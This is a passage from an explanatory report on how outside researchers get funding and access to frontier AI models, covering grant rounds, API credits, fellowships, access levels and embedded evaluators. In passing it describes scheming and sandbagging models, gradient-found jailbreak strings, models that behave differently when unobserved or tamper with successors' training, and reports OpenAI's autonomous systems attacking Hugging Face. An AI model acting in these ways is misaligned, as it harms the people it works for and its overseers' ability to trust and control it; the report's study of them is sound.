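The calls used the Forum's definition of a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A model therefore stops qualifying once a better one has been in wide use for a year. Several companies' models can qualify at once, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains that the definition is deliberately broader than the current state of the art.

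The rule permits most of the research an outsider can do with an ordinary account. A researcher could red-team a public chatbot, build an agent on a commercial API and test it, or measure whether a released model makes novices better at a task. An open-weight model should also qualify if it is good enough, which would allow some white-box research.

It excludes models still in training and models that a company uses only internally. It also largely excludes small models that researchers build to isolate a single effect. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment would have fit poorly, because most of its models were small research versions that no customer could use. A project that trains a small model to deceive so that researchers can study how deception arises would also fit poorly, unless they could do the same with a frontier model.

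There are sensible reasons for such a rule. The fund offered money, and a project on an unreleased model would also have needed the developer's permission. Results about models in public use are also immediately relevant to the people using them. But under this rule, grantees can discover that a model is dangerous only after the public has it. The rule also let the companies influence what their money could be used to study, since any model a company held back was ineligible.

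The biosecurity call was the exception because it covered applications of frontier models and relevant tools, such as specialized software for biological design. The research still had to apply directly to frontier models, but a project did not have to center on them.

### The second round

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients in December 2025. They shared more than $5.2 million, an average of about $473,000 each. The Forum did not publish the individual amounts.

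| Recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect biological threats |
| Morgan State University | Comparing people's cybersecurity work with and without AI tools |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer |
| University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in regulating groups of AI agents |
| Apollo Research | Black-box monitors for scheming by AI agents |
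| FAR.AI | Measuring the "safety-adversary gap" in language models |
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for experimental design by AI |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of AI agents |
| Nemesys Insights | A cybersecurity benchmark and a human uplift study |
| SecureBio | Testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |

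Only four of the 11 are universities, and the other seven are companies, nonprofits and research institutes. If the fund kept to its budget caps, the universities received at most $2.4 million in total, about half of what OpenAI's nonprofit paid to American institutions through the fast grants. The one-year limit may help explain why so few are universities, and so may the subject, since several of the other seven specialize in testing models for dangerous capabilities. Without a list of applicants, it is impossible to tell whether universities did badly in the competition or just applied less often.

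SecureBio and Nemesys Insights had also worked for the fund before. The reviewers may have trusted groups that had delivered earlier work, or the invited first round may have given its participants an advantage in the open round, or both.

The Forum received over 100 proposals and funded 11 projects across all three calls, though the fund had aimed to support eight to ten in biosecurity and cybersecurity alone. The success rate was roughly one in ten or slightly lower, far higher than the rate for fast grants, which was just under 2 percent. The Forum counted synthetic content among the round's subjects, but none of the winning titles mentions it.

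Morgan State and Nemesys Insights both planned to measure how people perform with AI, so they needed cash rather than credits. Apollo Research's project, by contrast, concerned black-box monitors, which look for signs of scheming in what an AI system does. A scheming system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Outsiders can develop such a monitor on public models, and a developer could later use it on its own models.

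The fund was slow. Applicants submitted proposals in January 2025, and the Forum made the awards ten months later, in November, though projects could last at most a year. OpenAI, by contrast, had promised its applicants an answer within four weeks. Any proposal that named a particular model was probably out of date by the time the money came, a serious drawback for a fund that required researchers to study frontier models.

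### Who decided while Meridian ran the fund

Meridian, a nonprofit consultancy founded in 1997, had worked on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health, but did not specialize in AI. The companies' original plan gave it an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience, so the companies had input from the beginning. It is unclear how many seats their experts held, or whether the committee chose grantees or only commented on them.

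The fund told applicants in all three calls that it was "independent of its funders" and that critical views of those funders would not preclude an award. This assurance was useful for, say, a professor who had publicly criticized OpenAI's safety record and wanted money to test its models, but it was narrow. A reviewer could still have marked a proposal down because of the applicant's criticism. The assurance also applied to the views applicants held when they applied, and did not cover what would happen if a grantee's results embarrassed a company.

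Applicants had to meet the fund's conflict-of-interest policy and confirm in advance that they could sign its grant agreement. The fund linked to both documents in its calls for proposals but didn't summarize them, so important terms are unclear, such as whether an Anthropic employee could review a proposal to test Claude, or whether the fund could ask to see a paper before publication. Asking applicants to accept a template in advance was also less flexible than OpenAI's offer to negotiate terms with each university.

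The Frontier Model Forum had ties to the fund even while Meridian ran it, and described the fund's mission as aligned with its own. But Meridian was a separate organization that held the money and issued the calls for proposals, and it did not depend solely on the AI industry to survive.

### The move to the Forum

That separation ended for reasons unrelated to AI. On May 12, 2025, with over 100 proposals waiting, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing. It blamed a financial crisis, a decline in new work and a poor funding environment for American nonprofits. It planned to lay off most of its staff and finish closing by the end of September, so the fund quickly needed a new administrator.

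The AI Safety Fund argued on its website that the Forum offered "unique value" through its close connection to the leading developers and its ability to match research spending to emerging safety priorities. The argument has some merit, because people inside the companies often learn about a new risk before outsiders do, and they know which tests they lack. The Forum's members had also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Research that starts from a developer's actual problem is probably more likely to produce something the developer will use.

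Yet the fund had advertised its independence from these same companies when it asked for proposals. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives oversee it. It says it does no lobbying. In late 2025 its board had six members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and most of them worked on policy or public affairs. The board had no academics and no representatives of the philanthropies that had helped pay for the fund. Amazon and Meta had seats but did not appear among the fund's supporters.

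This was a large change on paper, because the companies went from advising the organization that gave out the money to governing it. It is less clear how much this affected the second round, because the Forum inherited the topics and criteria Meridian had published before it closed. It is unclear whether Meridian had already picked some of the winners. The Forum reported that it awarded the grants itself after a "rigorous review process", but it did not name the reviewers.

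The funded projects do not appear to have been chosen to spare the companies embarrassment. Several test for serious failures in the kind of models the funders sell, and a monitor for scheming is of little use unless scheming is a real possibility. But bias could also have affected which proposals were rejected. Those proposals are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the roughly 90 rejected projects were weaker or just less convenient for the companies.

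The remaining money will be a clearer test, because the Forum can now choose the research questions as well as the grantees. It plans to support "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security, which can be a good use of the small sum left. The two rounds total $9.2 million, which would leave $2.8 million of the $12 million, enough for about six more grants of the second round's average size. But the Forum's executive director wrote in the annual report that the fund had already allocated more than $10 million, which would leave less than $2 million. Administrative costs might account for the difference.

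The plan also shifts the choice of projects from researchers to the Forum. Under the 2024 calls, academics could propose ideas within the field that the fund had not thought of. If the Forum first decides what counts as an urgent bottleneck and then looks for someone to remove it, the academic's role is closer to a contractor's. It is not yet clear how the Forum will find these projects or whether it will hold another open competition. In late August 2026, its page on the fund listed only the two completed rounds, with no new awards that year.

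## What do researcher access programs provide, and how far does it go?

The fast grants and the AI Safety Fund awarded money through competitions that took applications only briefly. Researcher access programs give away only the use of a developer's models, but OpenAI and Google accept applications all year, so a doctoral student doesn't have to wait for a call for proposals. The awards are small, and how much research they pay for depends heavily on the model and on how much text the experiment produces.

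### OpenAI's credits

OpenAI publishes the clearest terms. Each award is limited to $1,000 in credits, which work on any of its public models for 12 months. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need an active affiliation with a university or other research organization, though nonprofits that do research can also apply. All applicants must be in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI especially wants to support early-stage researchers and people with few financial or institutional resources.

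The reviewers check whether a proposal fits the program's priorities and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. This test is much lighter than the AI Safety Fund's eight criteria, which is reasonable for $1,000. OpenAI won't extend or top up an award, but a researcher can apply for another and describe the progress so far. The credits stay with the account and institution named in the application, so a postdoc who changes universities mid-project has to apply again.

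Some recipients reach rate limits, which cap how much they can use a model in a given time. Users with free accounts have to register a payment card to qualify for higher limits, and OpenAI places a temporary $5 hold on the card.

OpenAI has two different lists of the research it wants to support. Its grants portal, where researchers apply, lists alignment, fairness, societal impact, misuse, interpretability, robustness, and ideas from other disciplines such as philosophy. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, which directs applicants to the portal, keeps the first four topics but replaces the last three with human-AI interaction, economic impacts, generalization, and work that combines text with images, audio or video.

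The portal's list is probably the older of the two, because its wording closely follows an earlier form, also called *Researcher Access Program Application*. If so, OpenAI has shifted its focus somewhat from safety toward making models more useful. The newer list adds questions about which interface designs make AI systems more intuitive and how multimodal models could write better captions. Its alignment entry is also narrower, with OpenAI asking only how to bring AI's objectives closer to human preferences, while on the portal it asks how researchers can tell what objective, if any, a model is pursuing.

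But the change may matter less than it seems. OpenAI describes the portal's questions as examples and welcomes others. It may also have dropped interpretability for practical reasons, since credits provide only black-box access.

Unlike the current form, OpenAI's earlier form asked applicants what budget they expected to need and which of the "models available for researchers" they wanted. The second question suggests that OpenAI once offered some researchers models beyond its public range. OpenAI also said then that it would contact only the people it selected, but it now emails every applicant after the review.

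### Anthropic's and Google's credits

In an early version of Anthropic's program, alignment researchers emailed the company a two- or three-sentence research plan with links to their most relevant work, and Anthropic promised to reply within a few business days. Its External Researcher Access Program now receives so many applications that Anthropic says it can't reply to people individually.

Anthropic's program gives free credits for its standard models to researchers working on AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. Of the three companies' credit programs, it is the most narrowly focused on safety. Anthropic tells researchers in other fields that they can buy credits and run their own studies. The program still appears to be open, since Anthropic listed free credits for researchers among its voluntary commitments in July 2026. It is unclear how much each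 recipient gets.

Google offers credits and higher rate limits through its Gemini Academic Program. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* invites faculty, staff and PhD students in supported countries to apply. The higher limits could help researchers who need thousands of answers before a conference deadline. Tech Dev Notes' *pages/gemini-for-research.txt* (2026), a June copy of the same page, shows that Google reviews applications monthly and can withdraw access and credits at its discretion. Google does not state how much credit it gives.

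Google's academic program has some room for safety research but isn't dedicated to it. Its five areas of interest include robotics, scientific discovery and new agentic capabilities. Google lists safety only under evaluations and benchmarks, alongside factuality, reasoning and planning. But one academic featured on the program's page studies Gemini's robustness and safety, including whether pop-up windows distract an AI agent using a computer.

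Google also gives researchers in any field credits for its cloud computing service. PhD students can apply for up to $1,000, according to Google, and faculty and postdocs for up to $5,000, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. These general-purpose credits may be more useful to some safety researchers, who can use them to rent processors to run an open-weight model and inspect its internals.

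### How long applicants wait, and how many succeed

OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants receive their credits about four to six weeks later. Someone who applies in early April might not receive credits until mid-August. That is a long wait for $1,000, particularly when developers release new models every few months. Google decides on its cloud credits within six to eight weeks, according to its *Application guidelines*.

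Longpre, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) called researcher access programs "an inadequate substitute" for independent access to the models. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which draws on the same research, describes researchers who either waited for "unresponsive researcher access programs" or went ahead and risked losing their accounts. OpenAI's schedule and its emails to applicants address part of this complaint, but researchers whose proposals OpenAI rejects still have to pay for access.

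Outsiders can't tell whether these programs support dozens of safety projects a year or thousands. OpenAI's program pages and FAQ don't include the number of recipients or the acceptance rate, and neither do Google's. Anthropic's list of commitments includes its program but not the number of researchers who have used it.

### The larger offers for science

The biggest credit awards are for scientists who use AI as a tool, not for people who study its risks. Anthropic's AI for Science program used to offer up to $20,000 in credits over six months, mainly for the life sciences. In August 2026, Anthropic raised the limit to $50,000 per project and opened the program to more fields. It also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Anthropic says in *Claude Team plan for scientists* that AI for Science has backed "hundreds of projects".

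OpenAI's 2026 offer of free ChatGPT access for academics belongs in the same category. R&D World lists it separately from the Researcher Access Program and describes it as combining model access, training and practical help for scientific work.

A chemist can therefore apply to Anthropic for 50 times as much as a safety researcher can get in one award from OpenAI. The comparison is a bit unfair because Anthropic expects some science projects to need a great deal of computing, but some safety research needs a lot too, as the prices below show.

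### What $1,000 buys

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of its three GPT-6 models. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna costs 10 cents and 50 cents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for the company's leading public model.

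Suppose a researcher has a test of 500 questions and asks each one ten times, because a model's answers vary. That makes 5,000 answers. If each question takes 500 tokens and each answer 1,000, then on GPT-6 Astra:

cost of one answer = (500 × $10 + 1,000 × $50) / 1,000,000 = $0.055

The whole test costs $275, so $1,000 pays for three runs. It costs $55 on Sol and less than $3 on Luna.

These figures are based on short answers. Many models now write long reasoning before they answer, and the developer charges for that reasoning as output. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens, the same test on Astra costs $2,525. The award then buys about 1,980 answers, or just under four per question.

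An AI agent uses far more text, because it works through many steps and usually rereads much of its earlier work at each one. On Astra, a run that uses 900,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens costs $14 ($9 for input and $5 for output), so $1,000 pays for 71 runs.

| Model | Answers of 1,000 tokens for $1,000 | Answers of 10,000 tokens for $1,000 | Agent runs of a million tokens for $1,000 |
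|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18,200 | 1,980 | 71 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90,900 | 9,900 | 357 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1,818,000 | 198,000 | 7,140 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 22,700 | 2,480 | 89 |

Researchers can reduce what they spend on each test. OpenAI halves its prices for work that can wait, which suits a test where all the questions are ready in advance. For agents, caching saves more: the developer stores text the model has already read and charges a tenth of the usual price when the model reads it again. If 800,000 of the agent's 900,000 input tokens are repeats, a run on Astra costs about $7, including the charge for storing the new text, and $1,000 buys about 140 runs. But OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for very long requests, which agents can produce.

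$1,000 is enough for a useful question-and-answer study. It pays for a full test on the best model if the answers are short, or for a study on Sol that compares a dozen or more prompt wordings. In 18,000 answers, a fault that occurs once in a thousand would appear about 18 times on average.

It pays for little more than a pilot study of agents on the best model. Suppose the researcher splits the 71 runs between agents with and without a safety instruction, and about half the runs in each group succeed. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 23 percentage points, so only a very large effect would be detectable. Rare failures are even harder to study. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 100, there is about an even chance that it won't happen in 71 runs. Using Sol would reduce the margin of error to about 10 points, but the results would be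 about a weaker model.

This limitation matters because much of the interest is now in agents. Five of the 11 projects in the AI Safety Fund's second round were about them.

Credits also tie a researcher to one supplier. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 with human judgments about which of two answers was better, and found that the models weighed conflicting principles, such as respecting privacy and avoiding harm, quite differently from people. OpenAI's credits would cover only GPT-4o, so a similar study would need cash or other credits for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

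New users also cannot spend OpenAI credits on fine-tuning, because the company is winding down the service and has closed it to them. Existing users pay $100 an hour to train o4-mini, an older model, so $1,000 would buy them ten hours.

### Testing o3-mini before release

All of these credits are for models that anyone can buy. In December 2024, however, OpenAI offered outside researchers the chance to test its next models, o3 and o3-mini, before their public release. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) are dated December 20, and applications closed on January 10, so researchers had three weeks over the holidays to apply. According to VentureBeat, they had to describe their research focus and experience, link to earlier papers and code, and choose one of the two models.

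OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested that researchers build evaluations for capabilities with serious safety or security implications, or develop controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model might cause significant harm if OpenAI added no further safeguards. It encouraged them to focus on harms that widely used models could not already cause, which is sensible because early access adds most there.

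OpenAI said the program did not replace its formal safety testing, and it did not require participants to report back. The invitation therefore offered a head start on research more than a role in deciding whether the models were safe to release. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, so anyone who got access when applications closed had at most three weeks with it before its release.

Researchers from Mondragon University and the University of Seville in Spain still managed to use it. They ran ASTRAL, their automated safety-testing tool, on o3-mini and published a paper about the experience. Already having a tool probably helped, because three weeks is very little time to design a test from scratch. It is unclear how many others OpenAI admitted, or whether it has made another such open offer.

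Anthropic keeps its unreleased models for what it calls a "very limited number" of testing partnerships.

### Fellowships

Fellowships provide much more, but to far fewer people. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and an OpenAI mentor. They can work remotely or at Constellation's offices in Berkeley. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

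OpenAI's fellows do not get access to the company's internal systems. A fellow who wants to know how a model behaved during training would have to rely on whatever a mentor is free to tell them. The fellowship's priorities include evaluation, robustness, severe misuse, oversight of agents, ethics and privacy. It accepts social scientists as well as computer scientists and puts research ability ahead of credentials.

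OpenAI gives no amounts in its announcement and refers applicants to the application form. The figures reported elsewhere, $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, are the same as those for Anthropic's fellowship. The two companies may pay the same amounts, or someone may have confused the two programs. At $3,850 a week, OpenAI's 21-week program would pay a fellow about $81,000.

Anthropic's program provides roughly $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing over four months, based on the weekly stipend listed in the University of Chicago's notice to students and the computing budget Anthropic gives. The stipend alone is close to the $75,000 that OpenAI's earlier student fellowship paid for a whole year.

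Anthropic's fellows mostly use open-weight models and public APIs, so they too work largely without internal access to Anthropic's models. Unlike researchers who receive only free credits, they have a mentor and a larger budget. At list prices, $60,000 would pay for about 5,400 runs of the million-token agent task on Claude Fable 5.2. With that many runs split between two groups, the margin of error would fall from more than 20 percentage points to less than three.

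Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows in the pilot of its fellowship program, which has had more than 200 since early 2025. Over 65 percent of fellows have published work from their fellowship, including a study of how one model can pass on a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and develop the project with the mentor.

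Fellows don't need a PhD or previous publications, and many are probably not academics. Academics who become fellows may not return to their universities, since over 35 percent of past fellows have taken full-time jobs at Anthropic.

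## Which research questions can outsiders study with the access they get?

Credits and most fellowships let researchers prompt the leading models and study their responses, without access to the models' internals. Researchers can use this access to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they can rarely find out why it does so or what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

### From sampling to training data

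The most basic kind of access is sampling, in which a researcher sends a prompt and reads the answer. Any customer can do this, and a lot of red-teaming needs nothing more. But customers use a finished product, in which separate filters may block prompts or answers. If the product won't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the researcher often can't tell whether the model lacks the information, its safety training led it to refuse, or a filter blocked the answer.

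Researchers can learn more from output probabilities than from sampled text alone. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one, and sampling shows only the pick. If a model gives a certain one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, a researcher would need about 30,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The researcher could instead read its probability from a single request, as long as the API reports unlikely tokens as well as likely ones. For longer answers, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, so an answer made of three tokens with probabilities of 50, 20 and 0.1 percent has a probability of 1 in 10,000. This works only for an exact wording, so it does not give the overall chance of dangerous advice, which a model can phrase in many ways.

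Fine-tuning lets a researcher see how further training changes a model. It can also help expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. If a model fails a set of virology questions but does well after training on a few dozen similar ones, it probably knew the answers already. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Newcomers can no longer use that service, so they could not start a similar experiment on OpenAI's models.

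A "helpful-only" model is a version without safety training that answers any request, including harmful ones. It shows what someone might get from the model by defeating its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave a panel of experts such a model while assessing the biological risks of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The experts tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help them compared with a novice.

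With white-box access to a model's internals, a researcher can train a probe (a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input) to detect when the model is lying. The researcher can also use gradients, which measure how small changes in the input or the weights would change the output, to search systematically for a prompt that breaks the safeguards.

Researchers need documents to study questions that are more about the company than the model. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that argument using non-public material. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was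 very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. A researcher with only API access could have tested the model, but probably could not have checked the survey.

| Kind of access | A study it helps with | A study that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling outputs | Comparing how different prompt wordings affect refusals | Measuring how a public chatbot responds to dangerous requests |
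| Output probabilities | Checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | Measuring the probability of answers too rare to turn up in samples |
| Fine-tuning | Finding abilities that a model hides | Testing whether safety training survives further training |
| Versions without safety training | Estimating the harm a model could do if its safeguards failed | Comparing the same model with and without safety training |
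| Internals | Searching for hidden behaviors that a rare input triggers | Testing whether a lie detector that reads activations works on that model |
| Training data and documents | Checking whether a model has already seen a test's questions | Verifying what a company says about its own safety work |

### What analyses of access have found

In a 2023 report for the Oxford Martin School, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager investigated what access researchers need. Under structured access, researchers use some deeper tools through an API while the weights stay on the developer's computers. This answers the companies' most obvious objection to sharing weights, that a leaked model cannot be recalled. They also listed the sampling controls that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered, such as settings for how a model picks its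 next token.

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors with white-box access can run more powerful attacks, interpret a model's behavior more thoroughly and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. They also said auditors should see documentation, data and the company's own test results.

Two papers from January 2026 proposed standards based on such arguments. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classifies access by how much of the model evaluators can reach, how much the company tells them and how long they have. It proposes three levels, each including everything in the level below it.

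| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Querying before release, including versions without safety training and the model's raw reasoning | The system prompt, broad facts about training data, and details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Output probabilities, fine-tuning and control over sampling | Detailed descriptions of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
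| AL3 | Activations, gradients and custom training objectives | Full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

An academic with API credits, such as a $1,000 grant, gets the public product after release, with its filters on. This is less access than AL1, the lowest level, which is also black-box but lets evaluators test a model before release, turn off the filters and query a helpful-only model.

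Professional evaluators' access often fell short of these levels too. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. They found no company that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, and said that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They thought companies could already provide AL2 access because it was unlikely to pose significant security risks.

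Companies have reasons to limit researchers' access. Researchers can use output probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and a leaked set of successful fine-tuning attacks would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with secure APIs, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, which other industries already use. Their analysis is based on public information, so it may have missed access that companies gave privately.

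*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies the confidence an audit can provide on a scale from AAL-1 to AAL-4. It places the best current practice at AAL-1, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information and examine the whole organization. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. According to the paper, most outside assessments use only public products and information. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so through a custom contract whose terms are rarely public.

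These analyses broadly agree, but they aren't independent. Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote the 2024 paper and both 2026 papers, and the auditing paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all gained deeper access later that year. Their case for white-box access is still fairly strong, because much of it rests on published experiments with open models, which other researchers can repeat.

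### When the model disappears

A researcher who uses a hosted model depends on the developer to keep it running. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, a code-writing model, that it would withdraw the model three days later. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton pointed out that about a hundred papers had used it. Other scientists would be unable to rerun those experiments, and anyone halfway through one would have to start again with a different model.

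After researchers objected to OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex, the company said they could still use the model through its Researcher Access Program, which it had set up to widen access. This rescued some projects, but scientists who wanted to replicate a published Codex result now had to apply to OpenAI for approval.

A model can also change while keeping its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023. Other researchers could not have properly checked a paper that identified its model only as "GPT-4". Developers now offer dated versions that researchers can name in their papers, but this solves the problem only as long as the developer keeps each version available.

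Companies' retirement policies have improved since Codex. OpenAI publishes a list of models due for retirement with their shutdown dates. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring its public models, which is enough to finish an experiment but much shorter than most peer review, so a model can be retired before a reviewer asks for another test. In November 2025, Anthropic also committed to preserving these models' weights for as long as the company exists, but that would help only if it let researchers run them.

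Another reason Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to old model versions is that outsiders can then rerun a company's tests, which makes it harder for the company to publish only its best results. But a result for an old version may be of little use for judging the current one. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold.

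### Evaluators inside the companies

By 2026, evaluators were asking for access well before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that checking the final version is too late for some of the worst risks. For example, a model that a company already uses internally might tamper with its successor's training. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which testing the model alone cannot measure.

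In an earlier trial of this approach, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Pressure for more access grew after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, and Anthropic made a similar commitment.

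Anthropic acted first, announcing employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15. The six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can still require redactions. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

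The right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check METR's reasoning.

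OpenAI took a more limited approach. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles for assessors OpenAI published in September included time to fix problems before publication. Such delays are normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw before the company fixes it can help attackers.

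Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, including during training and internal use. The study goes far beyond what Apollo could do with its AI Safety Fund grant for black-box monitors. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

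*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives unusually detailed terms. Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. They will see raw reasoning, records of earlier training and test runs, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce, and it must approve the staff who take part.

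Transluce controls what its report concludes, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. It can report any serious flaw in such a model to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will also disclose what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which few academics who use a company's models can do.

The new terms give assessors more freedom than OpenAI's earlier contracts, which required its written approval before they published anything and treated all outputs from unreleased models as confidential. But they fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able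 to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but also concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

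None of the organizations the two companies named is a university. The closest to an academic partner is probably Transluce, which does public research but has no students or professors. Specialist groups can send several people to an office for months, accept security checks and publish a redacted report, but a doctoral student needs evidence that a journal can print and other scientists can examine. Universities could adapt, for instance by lending staff to an evaluator for a few months, but the academics would still face the same redactions.

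### Can open-weight models fill the gap?

Academics can avoid many of these access limits by using open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can read its activations, fine-tune it and remove its safety training without asking permission. The developer can't withdraw a copy that is already on a university's computers, so other researchers can repeat the experiment years later. White-box methods have also proved most useful on open models so far. Open models are often a better choice than closed ones for studying how a method works in general.

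Many developers of open-weight models release the weights but not the training data, and the largest models need expensive hardware. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if criminals fine-tuned it, but decided that few outsiders had the equipment or expertise for such large experiments. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead, and changed its fine-tuning process in response.

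A method's failure on an open model is a useful warning about closed models. If a lie detector works on one open model but not on another, researchers can't assume that it will work on Claude or GPT-6. A success is weaker evidence about closed models, which may be larger or have learned to represent honesty differently.

Researchers can sometimes check whether a result from open models holds for a closed model by testing it from the outside. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the gradients of open models to find strings of text that made those models ignore their safety training, then tried the same strings on commercial chatbots. The attack often worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly ever on Claude 2. The researchers could learn which companies' models shared the weakness only by testing them.

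*Emergent Misalignment* is another encouraging case because the effect appeared in open models as well as in GPT-4o, though its strength varied. Researchers can reasonably study the mechanism in an open model, where they can see the activations, but they can't assume that a closed model would misbehave equally often, since that rate depends on how the company trained it.

Results from open models are least likely to carry over to companies' own models when they concern abilities that open models lack or have only weakly. An open model that can't distinguish a test from real use is a poor guide to one that can and might behave differently when it infers that nobody is checking. Research on downloaded models also can't show whether a company's monitoring would catch misbehavior by the company's own agents, which is one reason evaluators wanted to work inside the companies.

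## What conditions come with model access?

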